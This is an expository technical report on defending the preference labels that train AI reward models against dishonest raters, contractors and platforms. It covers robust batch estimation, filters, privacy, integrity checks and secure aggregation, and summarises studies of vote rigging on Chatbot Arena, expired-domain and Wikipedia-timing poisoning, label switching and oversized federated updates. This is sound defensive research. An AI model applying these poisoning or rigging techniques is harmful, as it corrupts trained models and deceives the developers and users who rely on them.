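The defender's best estimate is the middle of the gap, so the floor is half the gap's width. In the running example, keeping the links lowers the floor from 2.6 points to 0.32. Sampling error from 95,000 honest labels is about 0.16 points, so tampering goes from by far the largest source of error to one roughly comparable with sampling error.

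None of this helps against the dishonest training platform, which can change five labels in every batch. Although only 5% of the labels are corrupted, every batch is affected, so the median moves by as much as the mean. The lower floor applies only to attackers who have to corrupt labels a whole batch at a time, as dishonest raters do.

### Finding the bad batches

Taking the median batch is enough to estimate a single yes-or-no share. The problem is harder when each record can take many values, as when raters sort answers into categories. Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm then needs time that grows exponentially with the number of categories, and their proof covers only α below 1/900, which allows one dishonest rater in the running example.

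Jain and Orlitsky gave the first polynomial-time method that comes close to the optimal floor. For a given set of categories, the method computes the share of each batch that falls in the set. Batches whose share is near the median score zero, and the others score the square of their distance from the median. The method then deletes batches at random, with higher scores making deletion more likely, until the total score is low enough. Each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing an attacker's batch. The method repeats this for whichever sets still look most distorted.

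The resulting error is of order α√(log(1/α)/m), or about 0.009 in the running example, ignoring constants. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020) describes the underlying idea as a search for excess spread, in which the defender compares the variation between batches with what chance alone would produce. If 50 attackers always choose the cautious answer, the variance between batches is about four times what chance would produce.

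The proved constants are too loose for batches of this size. With α at 5% and 100 labels per rater, the cut-off in Jain and Orlitsky's proof is 72 percentage points from the median, so a batch in which all 100 choices were cautious would score zero when the median is 60%. Their theorem allows α up to 40%, but its error bound includes a factor of 100. They report much better results in simulations. With up to 49% of batches corrupted, the method did nearly as well as an estimator given a list of the bad batches. A developer would have to choose the cut-off by running similar tests.

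### Filtering sources before merging them

A reward model has to predict preferences between answers that no rater has compared, which is harder than estimating a share. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) study prediction in general in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and a class of models is PAC-learnable if, with enough data, some algorithm will with high probability find a model almost as good as the best in the class. Much earlier work showed that no algorithm can do this when an attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of a single dataset. Konstantinov and colleagues show that PAC learning is possible if the data come from N separate sources with m examples each and the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources.

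Their algorithm relies on a distance between datasets called the discrepancy. To find the discrepancy between two raters, one takes every model in the class, computes its error rate on each rater's labels, and records the largest difference found. A small discrepancy means that training on one rater's labels instead of the other's would make little difference. The algorithm then works in three steps:

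1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Keep each source that lies within a set threshold of at least half of the others.
3. Merge the sources that remain and train on them in the ordinary way.

With high probability, honest sources lie close to one another, so they all pass. An attacker's source passes only if it is close to at least half of the others. Since most sources are honest, it must then be close to at least one honest source, which limits the harm it can do. The algorithm doesn't need the value of α.

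Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best model in the class. For many common classes, the bound is of order

1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m,

leaving out logarithms. (It is weaker if the attacker can choose which sources to corrupt after reading all of them.) The first term is the error from learning on all the honest data, and the second is the price of the attack. In the running example they come to about 0.003 and 0.005, compared with 0.1 for learning from one rater known to be honest. An organisation with its own honest data can therefore gain by pooling with others even if some of them are malicious.

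Theorem 2 applies to any learner that merges all the data and then runs a single-source method, however robust that method is. For some distributions on which a perfect model exists, an attacker can push the learner's error above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability greater than 1/20. For α = 5%, this bound is only 0.66%, but it does not shrink with more data, so the learner fails the definition of robust learning. The attacker is still confined to a fixed set of sources. The learner does worse only because it discards the record of which source each example came from, and merging after the filter does not cause this problem.

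Hiring more raters does not remove the floor on error either. Theorem 3 shows that for any learner, however many sources there are, some distribution and attack produce an excess error above α/(8m) with probability greater than 1/20, where α is the dishonest share of sources and m is the number of examples from each. If α stays fixed, lowering the floor requires more examples from each source. This lower bound falls as 1/m and the upper bound in Theorem 1 falls as 1/√m, so the exact floor for general prediction remains open. For estimating proportions, Qiao and Valiant had already proved that 1/√m is the right rate.

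The filter would be difficult to apply to an actual reward model. The developer would have to search over all possible models for each of 499,500 pairs of raters, and Konstantinov and colleagues leave the amount of computation out of their analysis. A large neural network can also fit a hundred labels in almost any pattern, so some setting of its parameters would agree with one honest rater and contradict another almost everywhere. Every discrepancy would then be close to its maximum, and the filter could not separate attackers from honest raters. The method suits simple models, or raters with far more labels than the model has parameters. It is easier to apply the general lesson that the developer should run any such test before removing the links between each rater's labels.

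### Privacy for a whole person

A developer might remove the links because raters were promised privacy. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) shows that privacy does not require removing them. The paper's algorithm receives the linked batches and adds randomness to the analysis. Its result satisfies person-level differential privacy, so the limit of e^ε applies even if a rater's entire batch is replaced, not just one label.

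Qiao and Valiant had listed privacy for each source among their open questions. Earlier work answered parts of it, but the methods either took exponential time, settled for a weaker kind of privacy or needed many more people than necessary. The 2026 algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs close to the smallest possible number of people. To estimate a distribution over d options to within an error of γ, it needs about

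d/(γ²m) + d/(γ√m · ε) + d/ε

people, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the requirement without privacy. For a plain preference (d = 2), an error of one percentage point, 100 labels per rater and ε = 1, the three terms are 200, 20 and 2, so privacy raises the requirement by about a tenth. At ε = 0.1 they are 200, 200 and 20, and privacy roughly doubles it.

The private algorithm also works when some raters are dishonest. If α is small enough, it can reach any target error above a constant multiple of α√(log(1/α)/m), the same rate as Jain and Orlitsky's method. Kamath and colleagues also prove that a broad family of efficient algorithms cannot avoid the logarithm, which is evidence that fast computation requires it.

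As with other forms of central privacy, raters must trust whoever runs the analysis, but the developer can delete the links once the analysis is finished. However, the algorithm estimates frequencies, so a private and robust method for training a reward model on linked batches would need further work.

### Honest raters who differ

The low floor of α/√m assumes that all honest raters draw from the same distribution. Real raters have different tastes, and a vendor that sends medical questions to nurses also gives different raters different items. Kamath and colleagues allow each honest person's distribution to lie within a distance ω of a common one, and their error bound grows by a constant multiple of ω. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound contains a similar term, so no algorithm can avoid it. If the common share is 60% and individual honest raters range from 50% to 70%, ω is ten percentage points,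 much larger than the half a percentage point that α/√m would give.

That term reflects a demanding goal. Honest raters might all differ from the common distribution in the same direction, and then nobody could recover it, even without an attack. A developer who only wants the honest raters' average opinion has an easier task. Suppose their shares scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of ten points. The shares observed in their batches then have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Fifty attackers whose shares are two standard deviations above the mean, at 82%, raise the average by 1.1 points. The links still limit the damage, because without them the attackers could always choose the cautious answer and raise the average by two points. Collecting more labels per rater would help very little here, because most of the spread comes from real differences between people.

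These differences also make it harder to tell honest disagreement from an attack. If 50 honest raters from one community choose the cautious answer 90% of the time, their batches look much like an attacker's. Filtering out those batches lowers the error only if the developer did not want these raters' opinions in the average.

### Raters with few labels

A batch of one label contains no more information than the label itself. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, note that the problem is then ordinary robust estimation, where an error of order α is unavoidable. Feedback from product users is often close to this case, because many people click on a preferred reply only once. Keeping their pseudonyms reduces their privacy somewhat and barely helps the defender.

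How a developer distributes the work therefore affects security. If 5% of raters are dishonest, buying 100,000 labels from 100,000 people leaves a floor of 2.6 points, while buying them from 1,000 people leaves a floor of 0.32 points. But a smaller pool represents the public less well, and an attacker can reach 5% of it by recruiting fewer people.

### One attacker with many accounts

In all these guarantees, α is the fraction of sources that are corrupted. If one person can open many accounts, each account supplies its own batch, so α rises with every new account. In the running example, α would reach the breakdown point with 950 fake accounts, as many as there are honest raters. A vendor that checks identity documents and pays wages can keep such accounts rare, but a public website has more trouble doing so.

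Studies of Chatbot Arena show that an attacker can change its ranking with few votes when there are no defences. The site is a useful test case because its ranking, like most reward models, is based on the Bradley-Terry model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports simulated attacks on an offline copy of about 1.7 million real votes, in which the attacker could usually recognise the model it wanted to promote. Moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model to the top took 3,127. The estimated cost without any defences was $440. At the time, the site's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

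Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks on a similar copy with 129 models. Their most effective strategies raised models by about ten places on average with 20,000 votes, slightly more than 1% of the total, and a few hundred votes were enough for smaller gains. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a smaller public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They could move many models two or three places with votes equal to less than 2% of the dataset, and some models up to 20 places with 10%. The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a larger leaderboard is safer only because the same percentage amounts to more votes.

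Defences that rely on linking a rater's labels catch careless attackers. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a site that ranks generators of 3D models and requires voters to log in. Its operators compare each user's votes with the consensus and flag anyone whose pattern would be extremely unlikely by chance. They flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts this way. On the Chatbot Arena data, Min and colleagues found that a similar test worked against simple attacks. But when the attacker mixed in some ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attacker kept most of the gain in rank. An attacker can also spread the votes over many accounts, so that each has too few votes to test.

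Min and colleagues therefore also tried a filter that ignores which account cast a vote and discards votes for a model that past results show was clearly expected to lose. With the filter at its strictest setting, the most effective attacks still gained six or seven places.

Login requirements and rate limits work differently, by making it harder to get enough accounts. Promoting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 comparisons, because the site pairs models at random and the target seldom appears. If each account could request only 100 comparisons, the attacker would need about 2,060 accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concedes that an attacker who hires that many real people to cast plausible votes would still be almost impossible to stop. Fleisig and colleagues likewise expect verified logins to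 help, but warn that rigging remains hard to detect when a group shares the work.

A defender who doesn't know how many attackers there are can still calculate how many false votes a result can withstand. Khosravi and Huo calculate this number for each claim that one model beats another. Except with a small probability, such as 5%, either the claim is true or more than that number of votes were false. Their method treats the votes as a series of bets on the leading model. Each vote can multiply the winnings by at most a fixed factor, so the number of false votes the claim can withstand follows from the size of the winnings. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many accounts cast the false votes, and it holds even if the attacker watches the published numbers and casts every false vote in one burst.

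On about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, clear leads withstood 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or about half as many if the attacker could flip existing votes. The lead in the closest of the four pairs studied withstood about 200. In general, a model that wins 60% of a large number of comparisons can keep its lead if the number of forged votes is nearly 20% of those comparisons.

This method works on fully unlinked data, so it suits a website where accounts are easy to create and most visitors vote only a few times. But it gives up the advantage of batches, because the share of votes an attacker must forge to overturn a lead stays the same however many labels each person supplies. A developer with 1,000 identified raters gets a much lower floor by keeping the links, as long as the identity checks work.

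## Filters, integrity checks and what the attacker knows

After suspicious batches are deleted, anyone who can edit the file before it reaches the training software can still put false labels into it. A developer can detect such edits with a hash or a digital signature, but neither detects tampering that happened before it was created.

### What each check can catch

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single label changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. If the developer records the hash when the labels arrive and recomputes it before training, a mismatch shows that something changed in between. The developer has to store the recorded hash where the attacker can't change it, since an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match.

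A digital signature makes that substitution much harder. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker who edits the file cannot produce a valid signature without stealing the secret key.

Hashes and signatures reveal nothing about whether a label is honest. A filter can look for dishonest labels, but only in the data it receives. In the running example, the combination works out like this:

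| Tampering | Filter on arrival | Hash made after filtering, checked before training | Signature from the rater's device, checked on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater gives false labels | Possibly caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Vendor staff edit labels before delivery | Possibly caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Someone edits the stored file after filtering | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |
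| The training platform edits labels after the last check | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

Security engineers call the weakness in the last two rows a gap between time of check and time of use. The remedy is to compute the hash as soon as the filter finishes and check it as late as possible, ideally inside the training software. This doesn't protect against a dishonest platform, because the platform runs the software that does the checking.

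Signatures on individual labels also don't reveal omissions. If vendor staff discard some of the signed labels, the signatures on the rest remain valid, so each device should number its labels as well as sign them.

A developer can extend these checks into a provenance record, in which everyone who handles the file signs the hashes of the file they received and the file they passed on. If the two hashes differ, the record shows who changed the file, but not whether the change was legitimate. Legitimate edits, such as removing names or deleting bad batches, also change the hash. To find out whether a contractor made only those edits, the developer has to keep the original file and repeat the edits on it.

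### Content that changes after someone has checked it

Many large image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, and each user later downloads the images from their original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of the addresses belonged to expired domains, which anyone could buy and fill with different images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. One of the two was vulnerable on the day of its release, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had already expired.

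In a simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset, just 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the altered copy. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen image 60% of the time.

The attacker in that study could change the images but not the captions. Preference data has a similar weak point if the developer stores the labels in one file and the answers in another. Someone who swaps two answers reverses the preference between them without changing the label. To prevent this, the hash has to cover the prompt, both answers and the label together.

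Carlini and colleagues proposed listing a hash of every image, so that users could discard any download that did not match. This stops the attack if the dataset's makers computed the hashes before the attacker acted, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Looser fingerprints that ignore resizing would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to fool them. Developers can avoid this trade-off with a file of 100,000 preference labels, because it is small enough to store and distribute whole.

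People also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets included them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them.

Wikipedia has the opposite problem: an attacker can tamper with a page just before a permanent copy is made. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a page and edit that page shortly before. By a conservative estimate that ignores limits on how fast one person can edit, an attacker could have put false text into the snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English articles. A hash check would not detect this, because the hash would be computed from the vandalized snapshot.

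The proposed defences give editors more time. Visiting the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from an edit at a random moment. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted moderators would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50% to 90%. A developer who receives labels weekly could likewise hold each batch until the checks on its raters are complete.

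Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. Attackers did break into a major supplier of training data in 2026, but the published accounts describe theft. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had confirmed a breach. It began with malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach may have exposed how Mercor's clients select and label their data. Mercor's later account of its investigation, which the news site teiss summarized, also describes stolen credentials and exposed information.

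None of these reports mentions altered labels, but that is only weak evidence that the labels were intact. Extortionists advertise what they have stolen, while someone who had changed labels would probably want to hide it. The stolen information could also help a later attacker, since a labelling protocol may reveal what the developer's filters detect.

The LiteLLM attack shows the limits of a hash. The attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish their versions through the normal channel. The hash of each version would have matched every copy that users downloaded. Only a user who required downloads to match the hash of an earlier version would have noticed a difference.

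### A certificate for a filter

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to calculate a guarantee for a filter. In its setting, the attacker adds false data points to an honest dataset, the defender deletes all points outside an allowed region, and training then finds the model with the lowest total loss on the remaining points. Loss measures how badly a model fits a point, as the −log σ expression does for preference labels.

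If α is the attacker's share of all points, the bound is approximately

worst-case loss ≤ (average loss of θ on honest data) + α/(1 − α) × (largest loss of θ on any allowed point),

where θ is any model the defender cares to choose. The argument takes three steps:

1. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the honest points is at most its loss on the honest and false points together.
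2. Training minimizes that total, so the total is no higher than it would be for θ.
3. The loss of θ on each false point is at most its loss on the worst point the filter allows.

The defender then searches for the θ that minimizes the bound. This search also produces a candidate attack, which shows how close an attacker could get to the bound.

Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer one of two answers, and α is 5% of labels. If θ is the model that best fits the honest labels, its average loss is 0.611 on those labels and 1.204 on a label for the less popular answer. The bound is 0.611 + 0.0526 × 1.204, or 0.674. If an attacker supplies 5% of the labels, all for the less popular answer, the loss on honest data rises only to about 0.614. The bound is loose here because it counts the model's poor fit to the false labels as if it were harm.

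The certificate assumes that the honest dataset is large enough to represent new cases, that the filter deletes little of it, and that training finds the true minimum. Training can find that minimum for a linear reward on fixed features, but may not for a neural network. The defender also needs honest data to calculate the bound, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the bound to compare filters at the design stage, not to guarantee a deployed system.

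The third step of the argument also requires that the false points not affect the allowed region. Steinhardt and colleagues tested how much this matters on two image tasks. Their fixed filter deleted images too far from the true centre of their class, which a real defender would not know. Their fitted filter instead used the centre of the data it received, including the false points. The attacker added 30 false points for every 100 honest ones, so the false share of all points, α, was 23%.

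| Task | Error without attack | Certified limit, fixed filter | Worst attack found, fixed filter | Worst attack found, fitted filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1% | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 10% | 4% | 22% |

### How an attacker moves a fitted filter

Suppose honest raters choose the cautious answer 60% of the time, and the developer filters out any rater more than 15 points from the centre. If the developer knows the true centre, an attacker's rater can choose the cautious answer at most 75% of the time without being dropped. If the developer uses the average of all the raters instead, the attackers can raise the cut-off by raising that average.

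Attackers who control 5% of raters gain almost nothing by shifting the average, since they can then choose the cautious answer at most 75.8% of the time. With 40% of raters, they can choose it 85% of the time and pull the average up to 70%. The filter then keeps all of them and deletes honest raters who choose the cautious answer less than 55% of the time. If each rater gives 100 labels, about 15% of honest raters fall below that line by chance. The image experiments fit this pattern. When the attacker added no more than five false points per 100 honest ones, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the fitted filter, using a separate calculation that allows the region it accepts to move.

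A filter can also fail even when the attacker hasn't shifted it, if the region it allows is too large. Adding three false reviews per 100 honest ones raised a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. The dataset contained nearly 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was favourable, so the attacker had many ways to write a harmful review that the filter would accept.

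*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks against five common filters, all fitted to the mix of honest and false data. Adding three false points per 100 honest ones raised the error on film reviews from 12% to 29% and the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24%. Filters that looked for isolated points failed when the attacker placed false points near one another. Against filters that measured distance from a centre or a general trend, the attacker could keep every false point within the limit while choosing them jointly to do the most harm. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, all failed.

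The attacker in these experiments knew the honest data, the training method and the test questions. Three poisoned points per 100 are too few to move most centres far, so much of the damage probably came from points placed inside the allowed region and would have occurred with a fixed filter too.

### Trusted labels or a reward model as the standard

One of the five filters trained a model on all the data and then deleted the points that the model fitted worst. A developer does much the same by training a reward model on the collected labels and dropping the labels that contradict it. This removes scattered careless mistakes, but it can backfire when an attacker concentrates on one subject.

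Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 labels cover one subject, and honest raters chose the cautious answer in 4,000 of them. A dishonest contractor switches 2,000 of those to the bold answer before the file reaches the developer. The file now has 2,000 cautious labels and 3,000 bold ones, so a reward model that fits them will rank the bold answer higher. Its loss is 0.92 on a cautious label and 0.51 on a bold one. A filter that deletes labels that contradict the model's ranking will remove the 2,000 remaining cautious labels, all honest, and keep all 2,000 forgeries.

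Gold labels, which the designers write themselves, avoid this problem because neither raters nor contractors can influence them. They give the developer a fixed filter, as long as nobody leaks or edits them. Suppose the developer has 400 trusted labels spread evenly over the subjects, with about 20 on the subject the contractor attacked. A share estimated from 20 labels has a standard error of about nine points. The contractor moved the share by 40 points, so even this small sample would show that something was wrong.

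A small shift across every subject is much harder to detect this way. If the 50 dishonest raters always choose the cautious answer, they move the overall share by only two points, which is less than the 2.4-point standard error of 400 trusted labels. Reducing that error to half a point would take about 9,600 trusted labels, nearly a tenth the size of the whole dataset. Defenders need fewer trusted labels against this attack if they use the links between each rater's labels. The discrepancy filter of Konstantinov and colleagues relies on those links and needs no trusted labels, whereas an earlier method by two of the same researchers did.

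A fixed filter can also miss harmful data if it measures the wrong properties. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Whether it helps to see the data first

The contractor could read the labels before deciding which to switch. Theorists call such an attacker adaptive. An oblivious attacker commits to a plan before the honest data exist. A guarantee against oblivious attackers means that, whatever the plan, the method will probably succeed on the resulting data. A guarantee against adaptive attackers means that the honest data will probably be such that no permitted change makes the method fail. The second guarantee is harder to give because an adaptive attacker can exploit chance features of the particular sample.

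An example adapted from *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an attacker can gain by counting the labels before tampering with them. Suppose a developer audits a file whenever the number of labels for the cautious answer is an exact multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker, who can't count the labels first, can hardly affect the chance of an audit, which stays near 1%. An attacker who can count them needs to switch at most 50 labels to trigger an audit, and only one to prevent it.

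Few sensible methods depend on the data in such a fragile way. Blanc and colleagues proved that seeing the sample gives an attacker almost no advantage against a method that uses the data only through approximate averages, such as the share of raters who prefer an answer. As far as they knew, every method with a proof of robustness against adversarial noise could be written this way.

Konstantinov and colleagues compare two kinds of attacker who control whole batches. One controls a fixed set of sources, like a person who hires 50 raters. The other reads every source before choosing which to replace, like a hacker with access to all the accounts. The earlier bound for the researchers' filter, in which the attack adds an error of order α/√m with m labels per rater, applies to the first attacker. For the second, that term becomes α^(1/4)/√m, which raises it from 0.005 to 0.047 in the running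 example. The researchers believe the fourth root comes from their method of proof, which has to allow for every possible choice of the 950 sources that stay honest, but they do not have a better bound.

Consider a single pair of answers for which 1,000 honest raters choose the cautious one 60% of the time. By chance, some raters' batches contain fewer cautious choices. An attacker who discards the 50 batches with the fewest raises the average of the rest by about 0.53 percentage points. Replacing them with 50 false batches at 70% brings the total shift to one point, compared with half a point for an attacker who cannot choose which raters to replace. Choosing the raters therefore doubles the harm in this case, whereas the attack terms in the two bounds differ by a factor of more than nine.

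### Drawing a random sample after the attack

For methods that do not rely on averages, a developer can cancel most of the attacker's advantage by using only a random part of the data. Blanc and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and proved that it works when the attacker can only add records. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* extends the proof to attackers who delete or change them. The developer starts with a method that needs n records and is safe against oblivious attackers, and then does the following:

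1. Collect a larger number of records, m.
2. Let the adaptive attacker corrupt them, within the same fractional budget.
3. Draw n records at random from the corrupted m and run the original method on those.

The theorem states that the results will be almost the same as if an oblivious attacker had corrupted n records directly. No test can tell the two apart with an advantage of more than τ, provided that m is at least a constant times

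n⁴(ln d)²/τ⁴.

Here d is the number of values the attacker could give any one record, including its original value. If the attacker can only flip preference labels, d is 2, regardless of how many prompts and answers there are.

The proof must cover attackers who make the records depend on one another. Suppose opinion is evenly split and the attacker may change half the labels. After seeing the sample, the attacker makes it unanimous for whichever answer is already ahead. Any two labels then agree, but they may both be A or both be B. No single oblivious plan, made before seeing the sample, would produce that pattern, because a plan to make every label A gives only A's. However, an attacker who tossed a coin beforehand to choose between all A and all B would produce it exactly. The paper proves that, after random sampling, every adaptive attack is approximately equivalent to a random choice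 among oblivious plans. At least one of those plans must do as much harm as the average, so a method that withstands every oblivious plan also withstands the adaptive attack.

The developer has to draw the random sample after the corruption. Suppose the developer will use 10,000 of the 100,000 labels and the attacker can change 5,000. If the attacker learns which 10,000 the developer has chosen, they can make all their changes there and corrupt half the sample, which is the breakdown point for estimating a share. If the developer draws the sample afterwards, about 500 of the 10,000 labels will be false, almost always between 440 and 560. Drawing afterwards also prevents the trick with multiples of 100. The attacker can set the count in the full file, but the count in the sample varies by dozens from one draw to another, so the chance of an audit returns to about 1%.

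An attacker who can predict which data will be sampled has the same advantage as one who has seen the sample. Random sampling software starts from a number called a seed. A developer who publishes the seed early, or reuses an old one, has in effect drawn the sample before the attack. Wikipedia's snapshots were also vulnerable because the attacker could work out the order in advance. By contrast, the theorem implies that keeping the dataset itself secret adds little protection if the developer can obtain enough data.

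Few developers could collect as many labels as the theorem requires. With n = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ labels, ignoring the constant. With 100,000 labels, it covers a sample of only two. The true requirement may be much lower, but the paper proves that some tasks need far more data against an adaptive attacker. One such task is estimating the size of a population from a random sample of its members. If an oblivious attacker can delete records, the developer needs a sample of roughly the square root of the population, because a few members then appear twice and the developer can estimate the size from the rate of repeats. An adaptive attacker can find and delete those repeats, so the developer needs a sample roughly as large as the population. A later revision also cites a learning task, with infinitely many possible records, that is feasible against oblivious attackers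 but impossible against adaptive ones.

The same order of steps makes a small audit effective. The developer can hash a delivered file, so that nobody can change it unnoticed, then draw 100 labels at random and compare them with the records on the raters' devices. If vendor staff changed 5% of the labels, the audit has a 0.6% chance of missing every change. If the staff knew before delivery which 100 labels the developer would check, they could change only the others.

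## Hiding individual contributions inside a sum

All the checks described so far require someone to read the labels. A developer who has promised raters not to read their labels can leave them on the raters' devices and collect only totals. This protects raters better than deleting their names, but it also protects dishonest raters, because the developer no longer has a list of labels to filter or audit.

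### Federated training

In federated training, the data stays on users' devices, known as clients, whereas in ordinary training a server holds it. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and returns an update, which lists the changes it made to the model's parameters. The server then averages the updates and applies the average to the model.

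Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. The text messages never leave the phones, but someone who inspects a single phone's update can sometimes work out which words its owner typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, which reveals at most that somebody in the group typed a given word. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server this sum and nothing else.

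The protocol works for anything that can be added up. If the developer in the running example only wants to know how often raters choose the cautious answer, each rater's device can count the cautious choices among its 100 labels, and the protocol can add the 1,000 counts.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three raters chose the cautious answer 58, 63 and 61 times. Each pair of their devices agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One device adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. The devices calculate modulo 1,000, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 999. For example, −1,094 becomes 906.

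| Rater | Count | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | +417, +250 | 725 |
| 2 | 63 | −417, +905 | 551 |
| 3 | 61 | −250, −905 | 906 |

The messages add up to 2,182, or 182 modulo 1,000, which is the sum of the three counts. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so it reveals nothing. Unlike the random flips of local differential privacy, the masks add no noise to the result.

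Phones often lose their connection, and if one disappears after agreeing on its masks, those masks don't cancel in the total. Each client therefore splits the key to its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. If enough clients stay online, the server can use their shares to rebuild the key and remove the leftover masks. But if the missing client's message was merely late, the server then has both the message and the masks, and can read the input. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask and distributes shares of that too. The other clients will help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the private mask of any given client, but never both.

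For 1,024 clients that each send about a million 16-bit numbers, the protocol increases the data each client transfers by a factor of 1.73. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers each, the prototype server took about 5 seconds when every client stayed online and nearly 7 minutes when 30% dropped out. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a later protocol in which each client's work grows much more slowly with the number of clients.

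The basic version keeps inputs private from a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. A stronger version also protects them from a server that lies about which clients have dropped out. This version needs a trusted registry of clients' keys, because otherwise the server could group a real client with fake ones and recover its input.

### What one dishonest client can do

Bonawitz and colleagues state that their protocol does not check what clients enter. If the third rater enters 161 instead of 61, the device sends 6 instead of 906, and the total becomes 282. The server computes 282 cautious choices out of 300, or 94%, which is a possible result even though no rater can choose the cautious answer 161 times out of 100.

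Even among 1,000 raters, one can distort the result. If 999 honest raters average 60 cautious choices and the last one enters 20,060, the total is 80,000 out of 100,000, and the measured share rises from 60% to 80%. Like the ordinary mean, an unchecked secure sum has a breakdown point of effectively zero, but the secure sum also hides the absurd entry from the developer.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the same weakness in federated training. They simulated an attacker who controlled one client in one round and wanted the model to misclassify a chosen kind of image. The attacker trained an update for that purpose and multiplied it by 30 in a test on handwritten digits and by 100 in a test on photographs. The enlarged update dominated the average, and the model learned the misclassification in that round.

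Robust aggregation rules are the usual defence. The median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, treat each parameter separately. Distance-based rules such as Krum compare whole updates and pick the one closest to its neighbours. None of these rules can work from a sum. For example, counts of 58, 63 and 61 have the same total as 0, 82 and 100, but their medians are 61 and 82. Other defences need even more detail. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compares each client's update with that client's earlier ones.

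### Proofs that a contribution is within bounds

A client can prove that its contribution is within a permitted range without revealing it. The client first sends a commitment, which hides the value from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify a statement about the hidden value without learning anything else. The proof must show both that the value is in range and that the masked message contains that same value, since a client could otherwise commit to 61 and send 161.

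The same method can limit the norm of an update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the honest updates average μ and the server accepts only updates with a norm of at most B. If the attacker controls a fraction α of clients, whose updates average z, the overall average is

(1 − α)μ + αz = μ + α(z − μ).

The bias is α(z − μ). The norms of z and μ are each at most B, so the norm of the bias is at most 2αB. Late in training, honest updates are small or largely cancel out, so the limit is closer to αB. Adding clients does not reduce this limit.

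In the running example, each count must lie between 0 and 100. If all 50 attackers enter 100 while honest raters average 60, the attackers raise the average by two percentage points. They could do the same on unmodified software by always choosing the cautious answer, so the proof removes the advantage of forging messages. If the developer could see each rater's batch, the attackers could raise the average by only 0.32 points, but a sum hides the spread that would expose unusual raters.

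A narrower range lowers the bias. If the developer accepts only counts from 45 to 75, the attackers can add just 0.75 points. But if honest raters' tastes vary as much as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 11 points in their observed shares, about one honest rater in six would have a count outside the range.

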